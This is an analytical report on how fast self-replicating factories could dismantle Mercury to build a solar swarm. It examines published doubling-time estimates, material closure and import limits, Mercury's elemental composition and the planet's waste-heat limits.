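*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) uses two rough methods to estimate a first doubling time of about a year. American manufacturing uses physical capital worth roughly twice the value it adds each year, so at first sight it could reproduce itself in two years. Running factories day and night would shorten that time, and better management by AI might shorten it further by a factor of two to four.

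The other method estimates how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people at $40,000 a year does so in five months. But new robots need new factories, and building one in weeks instead of a year or two would be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. Their appendix is less definite and ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades".

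They expect growth to speed up from there. In many industries, costs fall by half each time total production doubles a few times, and they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. They use biology to gauge how far this could go. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so machines of similar complexity might eventually double as quickly.

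This acceleration can shorten a forecast from decades to years. If each doubling takes a year, the roughly 55 doublings from one square kilometre of collector to a complete swarm take 55 years. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings until it reaches a week, the same growth takes between six and seven years. It takes about three years if the doubling time halves after every doubling, and about ten if it halves after every five (own arithmetic).

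Learning might not continue this smoothly. When Davidson and Hadshar extend the most favourable learning curve to the largest number of robots Earth could power, they get a doubling time of less than a second, which shows that such curves are unreliable far outside the range of the data. They also warn that other equipment that has improved more slowly could slow the growth of the rest. Cheaper robots would not shorten delays caused by furnace linings or orbits. Binder's payback times are stronger evidence that doubling in weeks is possible, but only for the power supply.

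### Older designs

Engineers chose doubling times for self-copying factories long before anyone calculated them from industrial statistics. The lunar factory that Armstrong and Sandberg cite comes from a 1980 NASA summer study, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The team imagined a 100-tonne seed factory that would land on the Moon and copy itself within a year. The seed included 12 tonnes of robots to pave the ground and 4.4 tonnes of mining robots.

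That year was a target the factory had to meet. To prove that it could, someone would have had to list every part in the seed and show that its workshops could make them all in time. The 100 tonnes were also a choice. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle trace that choice partly to what NASA expected to be able to launch. For comparison, Binder's aluminium cell weighs twice as much as the seed.

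Robert Freitas, one of the editors of the NASA study, also designed a space probe that would copy itself. Freitas and Merkle list its mass as 443 tonnes and its replication time as 53.7 years. It is about four times as heavy as the lunar seed but takes more than fifty times as long to copy itself.

The most optimistic of the older proposals came from Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt in 1995. They wanted to remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and according to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, they concluded that the machinery would be unaffordable unless it built itself. They proposed a colony of small robots, called auxons, on a patch of desert. Some would carry dirt to electric furnaces, which would reach up to 2,300 °C and separate it into iron, aluminium, silicon and other common elements. Others would turn these products into parts, solar panels and more robots. The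 robots would be 10 to 30 centimetres long and run on ceramic tracks that also supplied their power. Their number would double every three to six months, according to Freitas and Merkle. Lackner and Wendt did not specify what the robots, or the plant that made their chips, would consist of.

Freitas and Merkle compared these machines with 126 living species and found that replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass:

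t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^¼, with t in seconds and M in kilograms

Freitas and Merkle describe the three designs as lying close to this line, but the chart covers nearly 20 powers of ten in size, so a design that looks close can still be far off. The formula gives about 10 years for a 100-tonne factory, ten times NASA's figure, and about 15 years for the probe (own arithmetic). It is too rough to distinguish a timetable of decades from one of centuries. Freitas and Merkle add that copying time also depends on the starting materials, since a machine that assembles a few ready-made parts copies itself much faster than one that starts from raw rock.

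The trend does support building small. A tool a fifth of the size has a fifth of the distance to travel, and many processes speed up in proportion. A commenter on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a human-staffed machine shop would take about a year to duplicate itself. He cut the estimate to five weeks by assuming that the shop ran day and night, used shorter-lived equipment and, above all, had everything made five times smaller. He noted that some equipment, including ovens and electric motors, gains less from being smaller, and ovens matter a great deal in a scheme that begins by melting rock.

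### What changes on Mercury

A solar collector receives far more energy near Mercury than on Earth. Binder's panel receives an average of 200 watts per square metre at a sunny site on Earth, because of night, cloud and low Sun. A collector in orbit at Mercury's distance would receive about 9,100 watts per square metre continuously, 45 times as much. If the same film worked there with the same losses, it would produce as much energy as was used to make it in 37 minutes. With the 90 megajoules per kilogram that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for lifting and processing, this would still take under an hour and a half (own arithmetic).

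The film wouldn't survive on Mercury. About half the energy used to make it goes into plastic sheets, which would melt or decompose in that sunlight. Nearly a third goes into moisture barriers, which a panel on Mercury wouldn't need. The vacuum would also make it easier to deposit thin layers of metal or silicon, since factories on Earth have to pump the air out first. A panel for Mercury would need a different design and might be heavier, but it would have to take many hundreds of times as much energy to make as the film before it needed even a month to generate that energy.

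The advantage is smaller on the ground, where night lasts about 88 Earth days. Binder's batteries take 3.8 megajoules to build for every megajoule they deliver, so batteries that supply a steady watt through the night would take about 29 megajoules to build, almost as much energy as that watt provides in a year (own arithmetic). The batteries also need air to work. The first factories would have to stop at night, draw power through very long cables, or wait for collectors in orbit to beam it down.

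Other familiar processes would need replacing. The copper and nickel in Binder's system are refined in water-based solutions, and his cooling equipment blows air over hot metal. On Mercury, water would have to circulate in sealed loops with almost no losses, and machines could shed heat only by radiating it or conducting it into the ground. Molten-salt and high-temperature methods suit Mercury better, but their furnaces are slow. Nobody has worked out how these changes would affect the mass of equipment needed per tonne of output, but the first generation of equipment seems unlikely to be lighter than its equivalent on Earth.

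Starting without any existing industry can both speed up and slow down growth. There are no consumers, so all output can go into growth. Binder calculates that an economy on Earth that reinvests only half its output would double every 20 months. A seed can also have the right mix of machines from the start. But its growth rate depends on having every step of the supply chain at once, and Binder's tables describe hundreds of industries that buy from one another. A small seed has to do the same work with a few versatile machines, which are usually slower than specialised ones.

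A 100-tonne seed needs 52 doublings to reach the mass of a complete swarm at 10 grams per square metre. The next table applies each published doubling time to that growth without adjusting for Mercury. The figures in the last column are this report's own calculations.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for 52 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, minimal solar design (power supply only) | 16 days | 2.3 years |
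| Lackner and Wendt, auxons | 3 to 6 months | 13 to 26 years |
| Binder, re-planned factories | 4 to 8 months | 17 to 35 years |
| NASA study, and Davidson and Hadshar's starting pace | 1 year | 52 years |
| Binder, today's methods with solar power | 17 months | 75 years |
| Freitas, space probe | 53.7 years | 2,800 years |

Every estimate except the one for the probe gives a growth time of less than a century. The slowest of the others assumes the least new technology, and its machinery doubles every 17 months. If conditions on Mercury stretched that to 34 months, the growth would take 150 years.

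### What the processing lag does

These figures describe machinery that can put its products to work almost at once. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors have to wait five years. In the rebuilt model the growth rate r follows from

r = k × exp(−r × lag)

where k is the area of collector that one square kilometre pays for in a year, 135 on the published inputs. Binder describes the same behaviour in a one-sector model in the third part of his series. When the lag is much shorter than the doubling time, growth depends on how productive the equipment is. When the lag is as long or longer, the lag dominates, and better equipment helps only a little.

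Raising the energy payback time from 2.7 days to 270, close to the year or so that ordinary solar panels take on Earth, would lower k to 1.35. A light collector that needs a great mass of supporting machinery could also have that k. The next table gives the time from the first square kilometre of panels to a complete, working swarm for both values of k (own arithmetic).

| Processing lag | Doubling time, k = 135 | Complete swarm, k = 135 | Doubling time, k = 1.35 | Complete swarm, k = 1.35 |
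|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 11 years | 1 year | 57 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 41 years | 2.3 years | 130 years |
| 20 years | 2.3 years | 132 years | 5.7 years | about 330 years |

If the collectors and their machinery took a hundred times more energy to build, growth would slow by a factor of about five with a one-year lag, but only two and a half with a twenty-year lag. The lag also limits the gains from better machinery. With a five-year lag, machinery a hundred times better than the paper assumes would cut the doubling time from eight and a half months to just under five. Binder's fast factories would therefore help the project little unless someone also shortened the lag.

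Whether that is possible depends on what takes up the five years. By Binder's figures for Earth, processing materials takes days and building a plant takes weeks, so manufacturing alone would take far less than five years, but moving material between orbits might take that long. Five years is nearly 21 of Mercury's orbits round the Sun. If builders could get each kilogram from the ground to a working collector within a single orbit, the doubling time would fall to 24 days at the published k.

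Delays in a small part of the supply chain could slow doubling substantially. Suppose that everything takes one year except for components that account for 1% of the energy needed to build a collector, perhaps chips or specialised bearings, and that these take five years. The doubling time rises from 10 weeks to 20. If the slow components account for only 0.1% of the energy, it still rises to 17 weeks (own arithmetic). Stockpiles and shipments from Earth can cover the shortfall for a few doublings, but the amount needed grows as fast as everything else.

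For the growth phase alone to last more than a century, the average doubling would have to take nearly two years. If the lag is five years, collectors and machinery would have to take about fifty times as much energy to build as Armstrong and Sandberg assume (own arithmetic). That could happen if the first factories on Mercury performed no better than solar-powered industry on Earth does today and never improved. A twenty-year lag would have the same effect even if collectors took as little energy to build as the paper assumes, but nobody has named a step in the process that would take that long.

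## What the factories cannot make from Mercury's rock

A steady doubling time assumes that the machines can make everything the next machines need. If they lack one kind of chip or one element, their growth depends on how fast someone else can deliver it. Closure is the degree to which a replicating system can make its own parts from local material, and the import share is the fraction of new mass that has to come from elsewhere.

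### Four measures of closure

Closure by mass is the share of a copy's mass that comes from local material. Closure by part count is the share of the parts list the system can make. Closure by energy depends on whether power sources the system built can supply the next copy. Closure by information depends on whether the system has all the designs, instructions and decisions it needs without outside help.

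One machine can score very differently on these measures. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a probe of less than 100 kilograms that would mine an asteroid and print parts from metal powder mixed with an organic binder. It would make 47 kilograms of each copy and take the other 23 from a store of parts brought from Earth. Borgue and Hein call this roughly 70% closure, but the probe can make only six of the thirteen groups of components on their list (own count). All its solar cells come from Earth, so its closure by energy is zero. People on Earth would also handle some of the navigation, because Borgue and Hein judged that the AI of 2020 could not run a large factory alone.

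The missing parts weigh little, but the machines that make them are heavy. The probe's metal printer weighs 5 kilograms. Printers that can make solar cells and electronics weigh over 100 kilograms, more than the whole probe, and the probe would have to copy them too. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016) describes the same problem for a factory on the Moon. It calls making nearly all of the industry's parts there vastly easier than making all of them, because building chip-making equipment would take up much of the industry's capacity each time the industry copied itself.

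Other small items cause similar trouble. A good bearing has to be harder and rounder than the parts a crude workshop can make, and the machines that grind it need good bearings themselves. Most lubricants and seals contain hydrogen, which is scarce on Mercury. Reagents, the chemicals that purify silicon or etch a chip, don't end up in the finished machine, so a closure figure based on the machine's weight omits them.

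Designs and software weigh nothing and are easy to copy, but factories can't make their own human operators. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory for Mercury that makes simple machines on site and gets most of its complicated machinery from Earth. The number of astronauts running it would have to grow with the factory. Metzger and colleagues begin with robots that people on Earth steer by remote control, which they think is workable with the Moon's 2.5-second delay. A signal takes between 9 and 25 minutes to reach Mercury and return (own arithmetic), so machines there would have to do delicate work without a human operator almost from the start.

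### What the published designs achieve

According to Metzger and colleagues, the 1980 NASA study of a 100-tonne lunar factory did not attempt to have the factory make all its own parts. Their own plan reaches that goal in stages. The first 7.7 tonnes of equipment all come from Earth and include about 390 kilograms of electronics, or 5% (own arithmetic from their parts list). These machines build a second generation, which is two and a half times as heavy because its alloys are poor. Later generations improve on it. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics on the Moon but imports the chips. That share then rises to 95%, 99% and, in the sixth generation, which has chip-making equipment, 100%. If electronics stay at 5% of the mass, making 99% of them locally means importing one part in 2,000 of the total mass (own arithmetic).

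Metzger and colleagues put these percentages into their model as targets, so the model can't show that anyone could reach them. But they do explain why the targets might be easier to meet than they look. The factory could use simpler machines that need fewer advanced components, and chips with fewer transistors than Earth's best would be good enough.

*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) plans for 95 to 99% local material. One spacecraft would bring the rest, which the paper calls "vitamins", in a supply large enough for 3,000 replicating robots. The paper counts this as 100% closure until the vitamins run out, which would happen after fewer than twelve doublings (own arithmetic). A 100-tonne seed needs 52 doublings to produce a complete 10-gram swarm.

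Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is more confident. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he regards self-replication as a near-term capability and looks for ways to build complex machines from lunar material. He argues, for instance, that this material could supply nuclear reactors like the Magnox type, an early British design. This argument concerns which materials are available and doesn't include the weight of a workshop that could turn them into every part of a copy of itself.

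Full closure is physically possible, since Earth's industry as a whole already has it. But that industry is enormous and relies on water, air and rich ores. *Mercury as a self-replicating factory pathway for swarm materials*, a research note by the volunteer group Project Dyson, lists as open questions how much closure Mercury's materials allow and what a factory there would have to import.

### Why imports end exponential growth

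Suppose that outside supply is S kilograms a year and that each new kilogram needs f kilograms of imports. The total mass M can then grow no faster than

dM/dt = S / f

While the system is small, it needs less than S and grows exponentially at its usual rate r. The limit takes effect when the system's mass M reaches S/(fr). After that the system adds a constant mass of S/f every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

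Even a generous supply of a million tonnes a year, far more than all of today's rockets lift into orbit, would limit growth to 100 million tonnes a year if the import share were 1%. With a doubling time of eight and a half months, a 100-tonne seed would reach that limit after 20 doublings, or about 14 years, when it would weigh about 100 million tonnes. Growth would then stay at 100 million tonnes a year, and a complete 10-gram swarm would take four billion years (own arithmetic, as in the rest of this discussion of imports).

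To finish the swarm's 4 × 10²⁰ kilograms in 100 years, the factories have to add 4 × 10¹⁸ kilograms a year on average. A million tonnes of imports a year then allows an import share of

f = 10⁹ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in four billion. A collector of one square kilometre weighs 10 tonnes at this density, so it could contain about 2.5 milligrams of imported material. That is one bare silicon chip less than two millimetres across. A swarm that catches 1% of the sunlight could have a hundred times as much in each collector, but that is still only a quarter of a gram.

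The limit is less severe if the collectors need no imports and only the factories do. Factory mass can then grow by S/f a year, and if each factory turns out p times its own weight in collectors every year, the total output after T years is

p × (S / f) × T² / 2

If factories make their own weight in a year (p = 1), the import share can be at most one part in 80 million for the work to finish in 100 years. The limit rises to one part in 20 million for factories as productive as Binder's aluminium cell, which makes four times its own weight in a year. Both figures assume that imported parts last for the whole project. If the parts wore out after 20 years and could not be reused, the limit at p = 1 would fall to about one part in 220 million.

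The table gives the completion time for several import shares, again assuming a million tonnes of imports a year and p = 1. It leaves out every other limit and the early years of exponential growth.

| Import share | Where such a share might arise | If collectors and factories need imports | If only factories need them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Borgue and Hein's probe | 120 billion years | 490,000 years |
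| 1% | The best case in the asteroid plan | 4 billion years | 89,000 years |
| 1 in 2,000 | Metzger and colleagues, with 99% of electronics made locally | 200 million years | 20,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | One gram of chips in a 10-tonne machine | 40,000 years | 280 years |
| 1 in 80 million | | 5,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 4 billion | | 100 years | 14 years |

A closure of 99% is thus too low for this purpose. In Metzger and colleagues' model, if every chip has to come from Earth, the mass to be launched grows exponentially along with the industry, and within a few decades the chips alone become too expensive to send.

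Outside supply could grow too. If shipments started at a million tonnes a year and doubled annually, a swarm with an import share of 1% would take about 31 years. The final year's shipments would be about two quadrillion tonnes. An industry able to send that much would itself have to be a giant self-copying system, so relying on it would only move the closure problem to another planet or to the asteroids.

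Imports could stretch the project from decades to centuries only if the import share fell within a narrow range. When only the factories need imports, a completion time between 100 and 1,000 years requires a share between one part in 80 million and one in 800,000. Builders who had reduced imports that much could probably eliminate the rest. The time they need to reach full closure is a more likely cause of delay. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, six steps of two years each lead from the first generation to the sixth. They warn that a generation could take up to ten years at the printing speeds available when they wrote, although casting parts in moulds would be faster. Six steps of ten years would add 60 years before the long exponential growth could begin. A larger seed with its own chip plant could skip most of these steps, but the first shipment would be much heavier.

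### What the rock contains

Even a fully equipped factory can't make elements. The best evidence about the elements on Mercury comes from NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft, which orbited the planet from 2011 to 2015. Its X-ray instrument measured the top few hundredths of a millimetre of the ground, and its gamma-ray instrument measured the top few tens of centimetres. *The Chemical Composition of Mercury* (Nittler, Chabot and colleagues, 2017) summarises the results, mostly as ratios to silicon. The table converts these to shares of the rock, using an estimate that silicon makes up about 26% of it, and shows how much average rock contains one kilogram of each element (own arithmetic).

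| Element | Share of surface rock by mass | Rock per kilogram of element |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | about 26% | 4 kg |
| Magnesium | 11% | 9 kg |
| Aluminium | 7% | 14 kg |
| Calcium | 4 to 6% | 16 to 23 kg |
| Sodium | 3% | 32 kg |
| Sulphur | 2 to 2.4% | 42 to 50 kg |
| Iron | 1.4 to 2% | 50 to 70 kg |
| Carbon | 1.4%, give or take 0.9 | about 70 kg |
| Titanium | 0.3% | 320 kg |
| Chlorine | 0.15% | 670 kg |
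| Potassium | 0.13% | 780 kg |
| Thorium | 0.16 parts per million | 6,500 tonnes |
| Uranium | 0.09 parts per million | 11,000 tonnes |

Most of the rest is oxygen. The main ingredients of mirrors and silicon cells are therefore plentiful. *Global Major-Element Maps of Mercury from Four Years of MESSENGER X-Ray Spectrometer* (2020) reports that the crust is richer in magnesium and sulphur than rocks from Earth and the Moon, but poorer in aluminium, calcium and iron. The carbon is probably graphite, which smelters use for electrodes.

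Iron is scarce only near the surface. Nittler and colleagues estimate that the metallic core holds 69 to 77% of the planet's mass, most of it iron, with perhaps 5% nickel. But the core begins about 420 kilometres down, and a project that needs only a light swarm might never reach it. If the collectors in a complete 10-gram swarm were made of aluminium, the builders would have to process the outer 27 kilometres of the planet. If they were made of iron, the builders would have to process the outer 95 to 135 kilometres (own arithmetic, for rock of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre).

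The most awkward shortage among the common elements is hydrogen, which MESSENGER found only in permanently shadowed polar craters, mostly as water ice. Metzger and colleagues plan to make plastics and rubber from similar ice on the Moon, but Mercury has too little hydrogen for plastic collectors. The Mylar film in the light sails of the *BLISS* design weighs only 2 grams per square metre, but a complete swarm made of it would contain as much hydrogen as a layer of water more than 400 metres deep over the whole planet (own arithmetic). The ice might be enough for seals, lubricants and reagents.

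MESSENGER did not measure copper, tin, iodine or caesium, so nobody knows how much of them Mercury has. It also could not identify minerals directly, according to *Mercury Lander* (2021), a study of a possible NASA mission to analyse the ground on the spot. *Global Major-Element Maps* describes the chemical differences across the surface as muted compared with those on Earth and the Moon. This might mean there are few rich deposits, though the X-ray instrument measured patches tens to thousands of kilometres wide and would have missed an ore body the size of a mine. Hot water concentrated the metal in many of Earth's copper and tin ores, and there is no sign that Mercury ever had much hot water.

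The next data should come from BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission launched in October 2018 and due to arrive in late 2026. It carries two X-ray telescopes (*X-ray Studies of Planetary Systems*, 2020). Nittler and colleagues expect better coverage of the southern hemisphere, and an infrared instrument may identify minerals. The mission will measure mostly the same elements as MESSENGER, so the amounts of copper and caesium may remain unknown until a spacecraft lands.

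### How a scarce element multiplies the work

The rock needed for one kilogram of product is

rock = (element's share of the product) ÷ (element's share of the rock × fraction recovered)

An element needed only in traces is therefore not a problem if the rock contains a similar proportion of it. Shortages arise when the product needs a much higher proportion of an element than the rock contains.

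Melting a kilogram of rock takes about 1.6 megajoules (own arithmetic, here and in the rest of this discussion of elements). Armstrong and Sandberg's budget leaves 81 megajoules for processing each kilogram that leaves the planet, which is enough to melt about 50 kilograms of rock, with nothing left for other processing. Melting the 14 kilograms of rock needed for a kilogram of aluminium takes 23 megajoules, which is within the budget, although separating the metal from oxygen takes at least another 29. Copper might exceed the budget. On Earth, miners process about 200 tonnes of ore for a tonne of copper. If Mercury had no copper ore, only rock with 50 grams of copper per tonne, roughly the level in Earth's crust, a tonne of copper would take 20,000 tonnes of rock. For a collector that was 1% copper, melting that rock alone would take 320 megajoules per kilogram of collector, four times the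 budget.

Ellery's reactors would fail the same test on Mercury if their uranium came from average rock. Builders would have to melt 11,000 tonnes of it for each kilogram of uranium, which would take about forty times the heat that the kilogram releases in a Magnox reactor. The builders would need a richer deposit or a way to extract uranium without melting the rock.

While growth is still exponential, the extra work delays the swarm only a little. In the rebuilt model, if each kilogram takes ten times as much energy, a 10-gram swarm is finished in about year 26 instead of year 21. Once power on the planet can no longer rise, the same tenfold increase produces ten times as much waste heat, and the work takes ten times as long.

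### Caesium, iodine, tin and copper

Binder's plan for a fast-growing solar industry on Earth shows how an element can run out even when each panel uses very little of it. He compared what his plastic-film system needs with the world's reserves, meaning the deposits that miners could work profitably today.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 terawatts (million tonnes) | World reserves (million tonnes) |
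|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Copper | 88 | 880 | 980 |

Caesium and iodine run short at around 100 terawatts, about five times what humanity uses now, and tin runs short at around 1,000. Binder thinks the shortages are manageable. Producers could get iodine from seawater at a higher price and switch to a light-absorbing layer that doesn't need caesium. Copper would become a problem only once panels covered most of the land.

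A complete swarm would deliver about a trillion times as much power as the first column. Binder's film contains roughly a tenth of a gram of caesium per square metre, so covering the whole sphere with it would take about 50 grams of caesium from every tonne of Mercury's rock, all the way down to the core. Earth's crust has a few grams per tonne. Even a 1% swarm would take half a gram per tonne. The film's iodine would require Mercury to have about as much iodine as chlorine, and in Earth's crust iodine is hundreds of times rarer. These shortages rule out the film's light-absorbing layer for the swarm, whatever BepiColombo or a lander may find, and its plastic would melt near Mercury anyway. The first few factories would need too little caesium or iodine to run short.

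Substitutes exist for the bulk materials. Silicon cells don't need caesium or iodine, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, as it does in Binder's long-distance power lines. Builders could also use mirrors and heat engines instead of solar cells, whose dominance in space Ellery considers a historical accident. One of his alternatives is a thermionic converter, in which a hot surface gives off electrons, producing current directly. Many existing thermionic converters contain caesium vapour, so this alternative may also need caesium.

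A substitute often makes the equipment heavier. Binder replaced silicon carbide switches with plain silicon ones because silicon carbide grows too slowly for an industry that doubles in weeks, and this made the iron core in his power converter 2.7 times as heavy. Weight increases of this size have little effect on the completion date. A missing element causes a serious delay only if it has no substitute, and so far nobody has identified such an element for mirrors, silicon cells or heat engines. Chips are less certain because making them requires many elements that nobody has looked for on Mercury.

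### Recycling in a factory that keeps doubling

The factories would have to recycle their reagents, including chlorine. Manufacturers usually purify silicon by turning it into trichlorosilane, a liquid they can distil. This takes 3.8 kilograms of chlorine per kilogram of silicon, but Mercury's rock contains only 5.7 grams of chlorine per kilogram of silicon. If a plant purified all its silicon this way and got its chlorine only from the same rock, it could lose no more than 0.15% of the chlorine on each pass. The chlorine figures in this discussion are our own calculations.

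Growth makes the requirement stricter, because recycling can keep an existing plant supplied, but each new plant needs its own stock. If chlorine takes one day to go round the loop and the industry doubles every eight and a half months, filling the new plants would take about 10 grams of chlorine for each kilogram of silicon produced. That is nearly twice what the rock provides, even with no losses. The builders could shorten the loop to a few hours or melt extra rock for its chlorine. They could also build near the north pole, where there is ice and where Nittler and colleagues report more than twice the average ratio of chlorine to silicon. Another option is to purify only the silicon that goes into chips and cells, which would help most if the swarm were made mostly of mirrors.

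The same reasoning applies to any catalyst, solvent or coolant that circulates. A growing industry needs enough to fill new pipes and tanks as well as to replace losses, and the faster the industry doubles, the larger the share of output that goes into filling new equipment.

### What engineers have tried

Experiments have tested some of the first steps, mostly for use on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues report testing equipment with partners on the volcanic soil of Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010. NASA's field tests up to then had produced oxygen but not a range of metals or chemicals. One method used hydrogen to extract oxygen from the soil, and the other used carbon.

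Extracting oxygen with hydrogen would work poorly on Mercury, because the method takes oxygen mainly from iron oxide, and Mercury's lavas contain almost none. Carbon can extract oxygen from silicon compounds, which are common there, and Mercury's graphite could supply the carbon. Even a process that has worked on lunar-type soil needs testing again on a realistic imitation of Mercury's soil, with several per cent of sodium and sulphur and hardly any iron oxide.

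For solar cells, Metzger and colleagues rely on design studies from 2001 and 2005 of machines that could lay down thin-film silicon cells on the Moon. They assume a 188-kilogram machine could do this. For metal parts, Borgue and Hein mention that the company Planetary Resources printed an object from powdered meteorite, a mixture of iron, nickel and cobalt. A printer on the International Space Station has made plastic parts since 2016, and Chinese researchers have developed one that shapes ceramics in near-weightlessness.

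In each of these cases, equipment from Earth carried out one step of a long production chain. The tests support the claim that local material can supply oxygen, simple metal parts and perhaps solar cells, which make up most of a factory's weight. They provide very little evidence about whether it can supply chips, precision bearings or pure reagents, and estimates of how much must be imported depend on those items. A more informative test would be to give a workshop only simulated soil and sunlight, have it build a second workshop, and weigh everything that people had to add.

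## How much waste heat Mercury can shed

A seed that needs no imports could keep doubling until it reaches some other limit. In the rebuilt version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the swarm sends 4 × 10²¹ watts to Mercury in year 30 and about 10²⁴ watts at the end. Some of that energy leaves with the cargo. The rest turns into heat, which the surface has to radiate away because Mercury has no air or water to carry it off.

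People noticed this problem long before the 31-year estimate. Armstrong and Sandberg credit their section on taking Mercury apart to an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, who thought the job could take about 11 days. In the mailing-list message *SPACE*, Leitl (1999) objected that Mercury is already hot for machines and that a little more incoming power would make it intolerable. If half the power became heat, Bradbury's schedule would require a surface at about 26,000 kelvin, more than four times as hot as the Sun's (own arithmetic, as are all calculations below unless a source is named). Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, 14 years after Leitl's message, includes no limit on waste heat, and Epoch AI does not mention heat when it praises the estimate in 2026.

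### What a hot surface radiates

The power that a surface gives off as radiation is

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

where A is the area in square metres, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε compares the surface with a perfectly black one, for which it is 1. Rough rock comes close to 1, but polished metal can be below 0.1, so a planet covered in shiny machinery might shed only a tenth as much heat as a dark one. The figures below use 1, the most favourable value.

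At 1,000 kelvin, each square metre radiates 57 kilowatts, so Mercury's 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres radiate 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. That is 25 times the sunlight that falls on the planet but only a thousandth of the power it receives in year 30 of the rebuilt model. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface at 2,000 kelvin sheds 16 times as much heat and one at 3,000 kelvin sheds 81 times as much. Cooling the surface from 1,000 to 800 kelvin cuts its capacity by nearly 60%.

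Mercury already uses part of this capacity to shed heat from sunlight. It absorbs about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is 4% of what it could radiate at 1,000 kelvin but nearly 60% at 500 kelvin.

Digging trenches or standing fins on the ground adds surface area but little radiation to space, because facing walls absorb each other's heat. How much heat escapes depends on the size of the planet's outline as seen from space. Builders could enlarge that outline, for instance with the tower-mounted radiators proposed in *Planetary Dismantlement*, a reply to Leitl. This section first considers the limit for the bare planet.

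### The time to lift the planet

Launch efficiency, η, is the share of the energy supplied to the launchers that ends as motion of the payload. Lifting the whole planet takes its binding energy, E, or 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The launchers therefore need E/η in total, and the part that becomes heat is E × (1 − η)/η. Dividing this heat by the power that the surface can radiate gives the shortest possible time:

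t = E × (1 − η)/η ÷ P

If half the energy becomes heat, the planet has to shed as much heat as the energy the lifting takes. At 1,000 kelvin it radiates 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts, so shedding 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules would take 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years.

| Surface temperature | Heat radiated (watts) | 10% launch efficiency | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 120,000 years | 13,000 years | 1,500 years | 140 years |
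| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7,600 years | 840 years | 93 years | 8.5 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 1,500 years | 170 years | 18 years | 1.7 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 470 years | 53 years | 6 years | 6 months |

Launch efficiency matters as much as temperature. Raising it from 50% to 90% cuts the time by a factor of nine, and raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the time by another factor of eleven. The formula doesn't include the power available in orbit, so once the surface is as hot as the machines can withstand, a bigger swarm can't speed up the work.

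These times assume that Mercury keeps its full surface area to the end. thequantummilkman mentions in a footnote that the planet would shrink, but doesn't adjust for it. The correction turns out to be simple for a planet of uniform density. When its radius has halved, it has a quarter of the area to radiate from, and each kilogram also takes a quarter of the energy to lift. The two effects cancel, so a surface held at a steady temperature lets the launchers lift the same mass every second from beginning to end. At 1,000 kelvin and 50% efficiency, that is 470 million tonnes a second. Removing all of Mercury at this rate takes about 22,000 years, two-thirds longer than the table's figure, and the same correction applies to every entry. (The material for a complete 10-gram swarm, at the same rate, would leave in 28 years.)

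It is hard to tell which column of the table fits the paper's inputs. The 10% column would apply if all the energy not used for lifting, nine tenths of the total, became heat on the planet. That probably overstates the heat, because some of the energy used to separate metal from oxygen stays in the metal, and factories in orbit could do part of the processing.

### Which materials fail

Ordinary silicon chips stop working at about 500 kelvin. If Mercury were held at that temperature, it could shed so little heat beyond the sunlight it absorbs that lifting its material into space at 50% efficiency would take about half a million years. The ground is often hotter than that. When the Sun is overhead, a black surface reaches 630 kelvin at Mercury's mean distance from the Sun and about 710 kelvin at its closest approach.

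Aluminium is the obvious metal for wiring on Mercury, where nobody has found copper, but it melts below 1,000 kelvin, so a surface that hot would need cables made of something else. Iron is still solid at 1,000 kelvin, but ordinary steel has lost most of its strength. At about 1,040 kelvin iron also stops being magnetic, so it can't be used for the cores of motors and launcher coils. Nickel alloys and ceramics still work, but chips and ordinary lubricants would need refrigeration.

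At 2,000 kelvin, Mercury's surface would be liquid. Silicon melts at 1,690 kelvin and iron at 1,810, and thequantummilkman puts the melting points of Mercury's main materials at around 2,000. The machines would have to float on lava or stand on a material that stays solid at that temperature. Tungsten, tantalum, graphite and a few ceramics would, but no spacecraft has measured how much tungsten or tantalum Mercury contains.

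Iron and silicates boil at around 3,000 kelvin, and in a vacuum they evaporate quickly well below that temperature. Mercury's surface would then turn to vapour and condense on any cooler equipment. The most heat-resistant material that thequantummilkman found, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000 kelvin. A launcher needs at least one solid part to guide the payload, so it could not work at that temperature.

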